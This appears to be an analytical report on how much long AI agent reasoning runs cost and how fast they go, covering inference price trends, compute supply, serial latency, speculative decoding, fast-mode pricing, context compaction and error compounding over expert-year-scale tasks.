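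METR's charts show AI agents completing longer and longer tasks, but not what those tasks cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether costs are growing just as fast. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year, and the cost of a task also triples, an hour of AI work never gets cheaper relative to an hour of human work.

Ord has a more general argument for why this might happen, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out and then disputes. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for getting the right result. Ord thinks this mostly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for longer outputs to get the benefit. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every customer, but someone has to pay for inference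 every time the model is used.

He also thinks reinforcement learning itself uses compute inefficiently. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for training raised it only from 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take two hundredfold increases in training compute, or 10,000 times as much.

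Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to pack more steps into each token. It gives the factor of 10,000 little weight, since OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis and training methods have improved since. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a *fixed* level of ability falls quickly, because developers train small models to imitate large ones, hardware improves, and newer models need fewer tokens for the same problem. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by only a factor of three in those eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five in a year.

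Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at 5 to 10 times a year. It warns that the small imitators are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that an agent with broad abilities may need to be above some minimum size.

Later figures show larger drops. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of a standard index of AI ability. At one level, the cost per task fell from $1.22 in February to 2.2 cents by August, a 56-fold drop. The firm, which makes software for neuroscience, needed a model to read about 10,000 papers, and found that the job would have cost several thousand dollars in March but now cost a little over a hundred. This is good evidence that short tasks in large numbers have become cheaper, but weaker evidence about research, where a model that is not quite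 capable enough may produce nothing useful.

DeepSeek's price cut in September is another example. The company says V4.1-Flash outperforms its older, larger V4-Pro in outside tests. If so, the cost of a log-based expert-year at that level of ability fell from about $580 to $140.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord looks at the best model available at each date and Epoch AI looks at the cheapest model that can still do last year's work. However, some evidence about the best models contradicts Ord. A separate analysis of METR's tasks found that the longer tasks a model completed did not cost more, relative to human labour, than the shorter ones. It also found that capping the AI's spending at one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length.

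Whether to wait a year depends on whether today's models can answer the question. Suppose the government has $1 million, which buys about 120 expert-years from Fable 5.2 in the log-based case. If today's models are good enough and Epoch AI's trend continues, the same money will buy 600 to 1,200 expert-years a year from now, so a project with no deadline should wait. If the question requires abilities that no model yet has, waiting will bring a better answer but may not save money, because the first model that can answer it may be expensive.

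A government with six months has less to gain by waiting. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, they would fall by a factor of two or three by the deadline, too late to use the savings. The government might sensibly start now on the parts that determine what to ask next and leave routine checking for the later months. Ord's point about recurring cost also matters less here than for a chatbot, because a deliberation that ends in a usable answer only has to happen once.

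### How many experts could one company run?

A low price per expert-year helps only if there are enough computers to run the simulation. In late 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated how many human equivalents a leading company could run when AI first matched top experts. His estimate, published on LessWrong as *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, was far lower than most people's.

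He started from OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024, about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour. He expected spending to triple each year, which over three years gives about $15 million an hour. He priced a top expert at $300 an hour and supposed that the first AI as good as that expert would cost ten times as much. An AI can also work about four times as many hours as a person. So

$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents.

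Earlier estimates ran to tens or hundreds of millions. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy reasoned that a company which has just trained a model can use the same computers to run it. He divided the computation used to train GPT-4 by 115 days to get about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and then by 10¹² operations a token to get 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run 300,000 copies of GPT-4, and he expected the number to grow tenfold with each new generation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested perhaps 100 million human equivalents for the first AI that could do all of a person's work.

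These calculations assume that a copy can do an expert's work while writing at a steady, fairly slow pace. Davidson's rate of ten tokens a second comes to 72 million tokens in 2,000 hours, which is between the speech-based and log-based cases. Greenblatt allowed that expert-level work might take vastly more. At $3,000 an hour, his AI would cost $6 million per expert-year, which would buy 150 billion output tokens from Fable 5.2.

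Greenblatt's estimate is easy to update. Denain and colleagues put OpenAI's annual compute spending at $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. If it grew at the same rate for another year, it would reach about $28 billion in mid-2026, or $3.2 million an hour. With Greenblatt's other assumptions unchanged, that would support about 4,300 human equivalents. If an expert-year instead costs $8,500, as in the log-based case, the same spending would support 3.3 million. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 800, almost entirely because Greenblatt assumed that an expert-hour of AI work costs $3,000, while the log-based price is $4.25.

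Neither price is conclusive, because the $4.25 comes from tasks that agents can already attempt, while Greenblatt was asking about an AI that could replace top experts at everything. If the government's question were at the edge of what models can do, it might pay something nearer his price, at which a thousand expert-years would cost $6 billion. Greenblatt did not expect such prices to last. He thought efficiency could improve more than 20-fold a year, and that a 50-fold improvement would turn his 20,000 human equivalents into a million. In the discussion under the post, he said the scarcity might last three months or less.

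One commenter there doubted that "human equivalents" was a good unit, since an AI might be 10% better than experts at slow conceptual thinking and 1,000% better at work that splits into many fast pieces. Greenblatt replied that the count is still a lower bound if the AI beats experts at practically everything. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to present models, which are much better than experts at some parts of research and worse at others.

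### The world's supply of tokens

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world could run only 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. It assumed that each worker would write 100 tokens a second throughout a 40-hour week, or about 690 million tokens a year, and that cached input would take almost no compute. The token figure is probably too high, since agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. At RE-Bench's 125 million tokens a year, the same hardware would support about 38 million workers. The estimate also seems to allow too little compute for input, which makes up about 40% of the log-based bill on Fable 5.2.

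Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) made a more detailed estimate. It used a hypothetical case in which all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token.

The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to keep in view. To generate a token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes in this case. One fetch can serve hundreds of users at once, so its cost per user is small. But each user also has a separate store of results for the text so far, and the chips have to fetch that again for every new token. With long documents, these fetches and the extra arithmetic take up most of the machine's capacity. Epoch AI calibrated its calculation against 111 real test runs and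 got these totals:

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | World output, tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

RE-Bench agents read about 58,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, so they fall between the last two rows. At that ratio, all those chips would need between 20 seconds and a little over four minutes to generate the 125 billion tokens for a thousand expert-years. Epoch AI treated each request as a single turn, with no savings from caching earlier rounds, so agents that use a cache well might take less time.

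The government would need only a small fraction of the world's supply. The chips come in racks of 72, and Epoch AI counted 48,000 racks. Even in the slowest row, a rack produces about 10,000 tokens a second on average, so one rack could generate the 125 billion tokens in less than five months. A larger model would need several racks, and so would running Greenblatt's more expensive kind of expert by the thousand. A rack reaches that output only by serving many chains at once, so it could not run a single chain at that speed.

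The supply of chips becomes a limit for the largest plans. An ensemble of 10,000 answers to the thousand-year question would take 10 million expert-years. On Fable 5.2, that would cost $85 billion in the log-based case, and at the slowest rate it would occupy every chip in Epoch AI's count for 29 days. Jermyn's two thousand years of research by a million people would cost $17 trillion and occupy the same chips for up to 16 years if a model had to write all of it out.

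Other customers want those chips too. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and thought demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It therefore expected the largest models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Since then, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have each been priced 20% below the models they replaced, while Gemini 4 Carbon's price has doubled with the end of its promotion.

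A shortage would weaken the case for waiting, at least for a buyer who needs the strongest model. It would also affect large buyers more than small ones. A buyer who wants a thousand expert-years is a small customer by 2026 standards, and would spend less than Steinberger's three-person team would if it kept up its spending for a year. A buyer who wants ten million expert-years would have to outbid much of the software industry.

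## How fast can a single chain of reasoning run?

A rack that produces 10,000 tokens a second is generating hundreds of texts at once, each at perhaps 50 tokens a second. A chain of reasoning that cannot be split into parallel parts therefore runs only as fast as a single text.

A language model produces a token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the output of the layer below by large tables of parameters. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again. The model can read a long document in one pass because the chips can process existing words side by side, but it has to write tokens one at a time because each token is part of the input for the next. An expert-year in the reference case therefore takes about 21 million passes, one after another.

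### Reading, arithmetic and communication

In principle, more chips should make each pass shorter. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in 2022 that eight times as many chips should make a model four times as fast at only twice the cost per token. Doing this five times would make a chain about 1,000 times as fast for 32 times the price, and anyone with enough money could then ignore serial latency. Companies don't do this, and Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025) attributes that mostly to the time chips spend communicating.

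During a pass, each chip fetches its share of the parameters from memory, does arithmetic with them and exchanges partial results with other chips. Fetching and arithmetic can overlap, so only the slower of the two counts. Both get shorter as the number of chips grows, because each chip has a smaller share of the model. Communication takes longer. In the simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token is

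T = 2Lrh(√n − 1) + max(pN / nB, 2Nb / nC).

The table defines the symbols and gives values for Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's downloadable models, running on H100 chips.

| Symbol | Meaning | Llama 3 70B on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| T | seconds per token | the result |
| n | number of chips | varies |
| L | layers in the model | 80 |
| r | exchanges between chips per layer | 4 |
| h | time for data to pass from one chip to the next | 1 microsecond |
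| p | bytes per parameter | 2 |
| N | parameters | 70 billion |
| B | bytes a chip can fetch from memory per second | 3.3 trillion |
| b | chains the chips serve together | 1 |
| C | operations a chip can do per second | 10¹⁵ |

The square root arises because engineers split each table of parameters along both its rows and its columns, so an exchange involves about √n chips. The partial results travel around that group twice, once to add them up and once to distribute the total.

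The speed of a single chain depends mostly on how long the chips take to fetch the parameters and communicate with each other. If one chip had enough memory to hold the parameters, it would need 42 milliseconds per token to fetch them and 0.14 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Two chips cut the fetching time to 21 milliseconds and produce 47 tokens a second. Eight chips produce 154 tokens a second, and 26 chips reach the maximum of 234. With 100 chips, the speed drops to 162 because communication takes almost six milliseconds per token, while fetching takes less than half a millisecond. Wiring the chips as a tree instead of a ring would reduce the decline, but each exchange would still take longer as the number of chips grew.

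Setting the derivative of T with respect to n to zero gives the number of chips that minimizes the delay:

n* = (pN / LrhB)^(2/3).

When n* is large, the shortest possible delay is approximately

T* ≈ 3 × (Lrh)^(2/3) × (pN / B)^(1/3).

Given these exponents, doubling the speed of memory reduces the delay by only about 20%, while halving the communication time reduces it by 37%. Halving the number of exchanges per layer has the same effect as halving the time each one takes. Google's PaLM partly achieved this by running two parts of each layer in parallel.

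In dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the number of layers (L) has tended to grow with about the fourth root of the number of parameters (N). Substituting N^(1/4) for L in the formula gives N^(1/6) × N^(1/3), so the delay per token grows with the square root of N. A model 100 times as large takes about ten times as long per token, so more capable models will often be slower. Google's best times for three sizes of PaLM fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, and scaling up from the smallest predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement, since the simple model behind the formula omits several effects that seem to cancel out.

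Erdil's full model adds limits on network bandwidth and a fixed delay of about 11 microseconds for each exchange and its accompanying calculation. An 80-layer model with four exchanges per layer incurs that delay 320 times per token, for a total of about 3.5 milliseconds. Adding chips cannot reduce this delay, though better software might.

### Drafting ahead with a smaller model

Speculative decoding partly overcomes the limit of one token per pass. It works because a large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model computes its own probability for each of them in a single pass.

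The software keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected set of probabilities. The correction gives the text the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone, so the method doesn't reduce quality.

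If each drafted token has a probability *a* of being accepted and the small model drafts *g* tokens at a time, one round produces on average

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

tokens. With five drafted tokens and 80% acceptance, that is 3.4. Suppose a pass of the large model takes 10 milliseconds and a pass of the small one takes 1. A round then lasts 15 milliseconds, or 4.5 per token, which is more than twice as fast as the large model alone. Drafting ten tokens at a time brings no further gain, because a longer draft takes longer to write and its later tokens usually follow a rejection.

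Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% among Llama models. At 80%, he calculated that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token and adds 66% to the speed of the 70-billion-parameter model. Research may benefit less, because a small model can presumably draft routine algebra much better than an unexpected idea, so a chain would run slowest at its most original steps. At 50% acceptance, the best speed gain in the example would be about 35%.

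### Why cheap tokens are slow

Most customers share chips with others rather than having 48 to themselves. Providers process many chains together in a batch, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. In the simplest case, an H100 can serve about 300 chains before arithmetic takes as long as fetching. Up to that point, adding a chain costs almost nothing and doesn't slow the others. Beyond it, adding more slows every chain without lowering the cost per chain.

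With many chips, the trade-off starts earlier because each extra chain adds data that the chips must exchange. A provider who wants fast service must therefore run smaller batches and spread the cost over fewer customers. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* compares the hardware to a painter who paints eight identical apartments in rotation. The whole job takes about 14 hours instead of 24, but the first tenant waits three or four times as long as they would if the painter did only their apartment.

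The next table shows the trade-off in Erdil's full model, with H100s at $2 an hour and speculative decoding. The economical speeds are those he expects providers to choose, given how much customers seem willing to pay for speed. He calculates the maximum speeds without regard to cost. The price beside each maximum speed follows from the number of chips, assuming they run only one chain.

| Model | Maximum speed, tokens a second | Chips | Cost per million tokens at maximum speed | Economical speed, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens at economical speed |
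|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | $71 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | $219 | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 460 | $2,400 | 61 | $4.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | $36 | 116 | $1.10 |

Doubling the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 61 to 122 tokens a second makes each token about 170 times as expensive. Real providers would do better by accepting a slightly lower speed and adding a few more chains. DeepSeek-V3 has a higher maximum speed because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so generating a single chain requires fetching only those.

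Some buyers could afford even the extreme price. At $219 per million tokens, a chain of a thousand expert-years in the reference case would cost about $4.6 million. It would still take almost five and a half years, and spending more would not shorten that on these chips.

### How long contexts slow a chain down

The speeds above are for short texts. As texts get longer, fetching stored results becomes a large part of the chips' work, because they must do it separately for each chain.

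Erdil calculates how much data chips must fetch to run Mistral Large 2, whose parameters take up 244 gigabytes. The model stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context, or 36 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. A single chain of that length would require the chips to fetch 280 gigabytes per token, only 15% more than with an empty context. Generating one token for each of 58 such chains in a batch would require over 2,300 gigabytes, nearly ten times as much as the parameters alone. The provider would have to slow down every chain, run fewer of them or buy more chips. Fetching the stored context alone would cost $6.06 per million tokens generated.

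A buyer with dedicated hardware would lose less speed. If a model of this design could handle a million tokens of context, one chain would need about two and a half times as much data per token as with an empty context. The shortest achievable delay grows only with the cube root of that amount, so it would rise by about 35%, provided the buyer added enough chips to reach it.

Newer designs store less. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its results to about 60 kilobytes per token, one-sixth of what Mistral Large 2 stores. Using the compressed form takes more arithmetic, which can become the bottleneck in models of this kind at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

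Some providers charge more for long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists twice the usual input price and one and a half times the usual output price for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. An agent that summarizes its history at 100,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, would avoid the surcharge and keep most of its speed.

### Speeds in late 2026

The reference speed of 100 tokens a second is faster than the standard speed of some leading models. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Claude Opus 5's output speed at 52.8 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54.

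The 750 tokens a second come from chips made by Cerebras, which builds each processor from an entire wafer of silicon. A normal chip keeps a model's parameters in separate memory next to the processor, while Cerebras and its competitor Groq put fast memory on the processor itself. A wafer-sized processor also handles internally much of the communication that would otherwise pass between chips.

A Groq chip can fetch up to 80 trillion bytes a second from memory, 24 times as many as an H100, but it holds only about 230 megabytes. Just storing a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 300 chips. Under the cube-root rule, 24 times the memory speed should make a chain of reasoning run nearly three times as fast. Erdil found that in 2024 Groq was two to three times as fast as the quickest service on Nvidia chips.

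Smaller models run faster still on such hardware. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a cut-down coding model, exceeds 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. OpenAI describes it as less capable than its main coding models, so it may be a poor choice for a question that needs a thousand years of research.

Ordinary AI chips can also run models much faster than they usually do. OpenAI launched an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the autumn, and Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed. If Astra's standard speed is close to Sol's, the top speed would be about 430 tokens a second. Erdil estimated that each new generation of Nvidia chips made models only about 25% faster at a given cost per token, so smaller batches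 and better software probably account for much of an eightfold jump within one generation.

A buyer might not be able to get enough capacity on the fastest service. When OpenAI previewed Ultrafast in August, it said on its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, that capacity was limited and it would choose customers by how well their work suited the service. The examples included live voice, customer support and security response, which are very different from a single chain of reasoning that would occupy the hardware for most of a year.

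### What extra speed costs

Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell a less extreme fast mode, which runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Anthropic charges $80 per million output tokens for it on Claude Fable 5.2, twice the standard price. OpenAI's September rates for GPT-6 Astra were $25 per million output tokens for customers who could wait, $50 for standard service and $100 for fast mode.

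The premium has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in early 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

Peter Steinberger's bill for 100 coding agents shows how much fast mode can add to the cost. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* says that turning off fast mode would have reduced the bill to about $300,000, "a 70 per cent reduction", although a fall from $1.3 million to $300,000 is 77%. The two figures imply that fast mode cost him between 3.3 and 4.4 times as much as standard service.

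OpenAI's *Speed* guide for its coding agent says that fast mode on GPT-5.5, Steinberger's main model, used credits at 2.5 times the normal rate and ran 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, turning fast mode off would have saved him only 60%, though his bill was in dollars and the guide's rate is in credits. By any of these figures, he paid much more for each unit of extra speed than a customer would now.

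He may not have needed the speed either, since his agents reviewed code, looked for security problems and fixed bugs mostly as separate jobs. For roughly $300,000, about 150 agents at standard speed would have produced as much text in the month as 100 agents at 1.5 times the speed.

Fast mode makes more sense for a chain that other work has to wait for. Suppose 15 of the government's thousand expert-years must happen in order. At the log-based count of 125 million generated tokens per expert-year and the standard speed of Opus 5, they take 411 days, far beyond the six-month deadline. At 2.5 times that speed, they take 164 days. If fast mode doubles every price, using it for those 15 expert-years on Fable 5.2 adds about $130,000 to a bill of $8.5 million.

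Anthropic recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks because it assumes speed matters less there. The government's sequence is an exception because of the deadline. The government should also avoid switching modes too often, since the two modes keep separate caches. At the first switch to fast mode, it pays the full fast input price for the whole history, which is $8 for 500,000 tokens on Fable 5.2. It also can't combine fast mode with the batch discount, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide.

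### From tokens to clock time

The table shows how long a chain takes if the model writes without stopping. The speech columns use the unrounded reference figure of 20.8 million tokens per expert-year, and the log columns use 125 million.

| Speed, tokens a second | 1 expert-year, speech | 1,000 in one chain, speech | 1 expert-year, logs | 1,000 in one chain, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (Claude Opus 5, standard) | 4.6 days | 12.5 years | 27 days | 75 years |
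| 100 (reference speed) | 2.4 days | 6.6 years | 14 days | 40 years |
| 132 (2.5 times Claude Opus 5) | 1.8 days | 5 years | 11 days | 30 years |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast) | 7.7 hours | 321 days | 1.9 days | 5.3 years |
| 1,000 | 5.8 hours | 241 days | 1.4 days | 4 years |

Even the slowest row is much faster than a person, who takes a calendar year to work 2,000 hours. Opus 5 would finish the speech-based expert-year 80 times as fast, because it writes about 18 times as quickly as someone talks and works day and night. By the log-based count, it would be about 13 times as fast. At that rate, a decade of one researcher's uninterrupted thought would take nine months, or less than three weeks if the speed rose to 750 tokens a second.

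A single chain still can't cover a thousand expert-years in six months. The speech-based version would need 1,300 tokens a second, which is less than twice the speed of Ultrafast and could plausibly be available soon. The log-based version would need about 7,900, more than ten times the speed of Ultrafast. In six months, a chain running at 750 tokens a second could cover about 570 expert-years by the speech-based count and 95 by the log-based count. At the standard speed of Opus 5, it could cover 40 by the speech-based count and just under 7 by the log-based count.

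Agents also pause between stretches of writing, and these pauses take up a larger share of the time as the writing gets faster. Anthropic says its fast mode mainly speeds up the writing and has less effect on the wait for the first token. Erdil notes that sending a signal to a server and back can take around 100 milliseconds. If an agent writes 500 tokens between pauses, the writing takes five seconds at 100 tokens a second, and this delay adds 2%. At 1,000 tokens a second, the writing takes half a second and the same delay adds 20%.

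Steinberger's 100 agents made 7.6 million requests in the 30 days covered by his bill, which suggests a pace in practice of roughly one request every 34 seconds per agent if all of them ran continuously. At that pace, the 250,000 rounds in a log-based expert-year would take 99 days, compared with 14 days for writing alone at 100 tokens a second. Some of the extra time probably went to running tests and other tools, which a faster model would not speed up.

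## Does reasoning keep improving when it runs for months or years of human-equivalent time?

The cost and speed estimates above extrapolate from one day of agent work, which assumes that the last month of a run achieves as much as the first. A human researcher often gets more out of the eleventh month than the first because she knows the project better. An agent may know it less well by then, since most of its early work no longer fits in its context window, and it may be building on a mistake from months before. How much such a mistake matters depends mainly on how soon a test, a proof checker or a competent reader can expose it.

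### When the history no longer fits

A model's parameters don't change during a run, so its only information about the project is the text in its context window. In the log-based expert-year, an agent writes 125 million tokens. If its tools return another 125 million, a context window of one million tokens would hold 0.4% of the full 250-million-token history.

The software running the agent therefore has to drop something, either by deleting the oldest messages or by having the model replace them with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The choice can make a large difference. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a set of puzzles that a model solves by taking one action after another. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions too, and the model scored 13.3%. When testers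 kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens. Some apparent failures of long reasoning probably happen because the software discards information the model needs.

Compaction still loses information, and over a year the losses could add up. The agent in the earlier example turns 100,000 tokens into a 10,000-token summary, which makes room for 90,000 new ones. It would have to do this about 2,800 times in an expert-year, and a fact from the first week would have to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of keeping the fact, the fact has a 6% chance of lasting the year. At 99.99%, the chance is 76%. A good summarizer will keep important facts more reliably than trivial ones, but it has to predict which facts will be important, and a failed experiment that looks trivial in January may explain a strange result in October.

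An agent can avoid the repeated rewriting by saving its notes, data and code to files and opening them when it needs them. Rereading 100,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 costs only 80 cents. Knowing when to look is harder, because an agent that has forgotten trying an idea has no particular reason to search for the record of how it failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to carry out an AI research project. A software fault forced the researchers to reset one agent's session 14 times and another's five times, and after each reset the agent resumed from its project files. The researchers saw no resulting difference in the quality of the two papers, so the files seem to have made up for much of the lost context. But both agents gradually stopped following their instructions. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore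 before choosing an approach and later ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit. The researchers attributed this partly to context compaction.

Notes may also be a poor substitute for experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test at Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and didn't improve, even though they had a scratchpad for writing down what they had learned.

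### How errors add up, and how repair changes the result

Suppose a chain has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and nobody ever repairs a mistake. The chance that the whole chain is right is

P = pⁿ.

At 500 generated tokens a round, a log-based working day takes about 1,000 rounds, a week 5,000 and a year 250,000. Treating each round as one step gives these chances:

| Chance that one round is right | Whole day right | Whole week right | Whole expert-year right |
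|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 90% | 61% | 1 in 72 billion |
| 99.999% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 78% |

An even chance of completing the year requires an error rate of at most one in about 360,000 rounds. For a thousand expert-years in one chain, the limit is one in 360 million.

People don't work anywhere near that accurately. They finish long projects because they notice mistakes and fix them. Suppose a check after every step catches a share *c* of the errors, and the agent then redoes the step correctly. The formula becomes

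P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ.

With *p* at 99.9%, a check that catches 99% of errors raises the chance of finishing the year without an uncaught error from practically zero to 8%. A check that catches 99.9% raises it to 78%. Several weaker checks can replace one that good, since three independent checks that each catch 90% of errors catch 99.9% together. Each additional independent check of this kind cuts the remaining errors tenfold, so a chain a thousand times as long needs only three more checks per step to have the same chance of success.

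Long deliberation would benefit this much only if the checks were independent, and copies of the same model are likely to share some blind spots. If 10% of errors escape every check, the agent makes at least one undetected error per 10,000 rounds, and its chance of getting through the year without one falls to 1 in 72 billion. Adding more checks of the same kind won't catch these errors.

Checks also can't always follow every step. A programmer has to finish a function before testing it, and an experiment may take a week. Suppose a perfectly reliable check comes after every *m* steps, and the agent redoes the whole stretch whenever the check fails. Each stretch takes 1 / pᵐ attempts on average, so the total number of steps is

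n / pᵐ.

Doubling the length of the project doubles the work, but the work grows exponentially with the gap between checks. With *p* at 99.9%, checking every 100 rounds adds 11% to the work, checking once a day multiplies it by 2.7, and checking once a week multiplies it by 149. A log-based expert-year on Fable 5.2 would then cost $9,400, $23,000 or $1.3 million respectively, excluding the checks. With a model that made a tenth as many errors, checking once a week would add only 65% to the work.

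The formula overstates how much retries help because it assumes every failure is random. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model's overall success rate was close to half, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long project may well include a step that the model always fails, which no number of retries will get past.

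### Time horizons of a working week

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

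Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, crediting the news site The Information for this claim. Faisal also reports that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is one-fiftieth of an expert-year. If the trend continued, that length would reach one expert-year in about 20 months and a thousand expert-years in a little under five years.

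The estimated chance that one of today's models would complete a year-long task depends almost entirely on which curve one uses. If errors occur at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete an expert-year of work about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. METR instead fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and this curve declines much more slowly. If the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, the chance is about 2%. Results from tasks of a few hours can't show which curve applies to a year-long task.

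METR's time-horizon measurements are already shaky for tasks much shorter than months or years. Before the November update, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that its task set has few very long tasks and that people often had to guess how long those would take. For GPT-5.6 Sol, R&D World reports an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or nearly six expert-years at the top. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust.

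Errors in the human times also affect the estimated horizons. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one way of correcting for noise in those times lowered the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate at which horizons grow is more certain than their length.

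But multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Between a week and a year, difficulty could again rise slowly, or it could rise unusually fast.

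METR's standard tasks are also self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. METR found in earlier work that agents did worse on messier tasks. A one-week horizon on the standard tasks may therefore overstate how long an agent can work on a question like the government's.

### Giving a model more tokens

METR compares tasks of different lengths. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute instead gave models more and more tokens for the same task. They tested six models from three generations, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The software compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs the software told them whether each answer was right.

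| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
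| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

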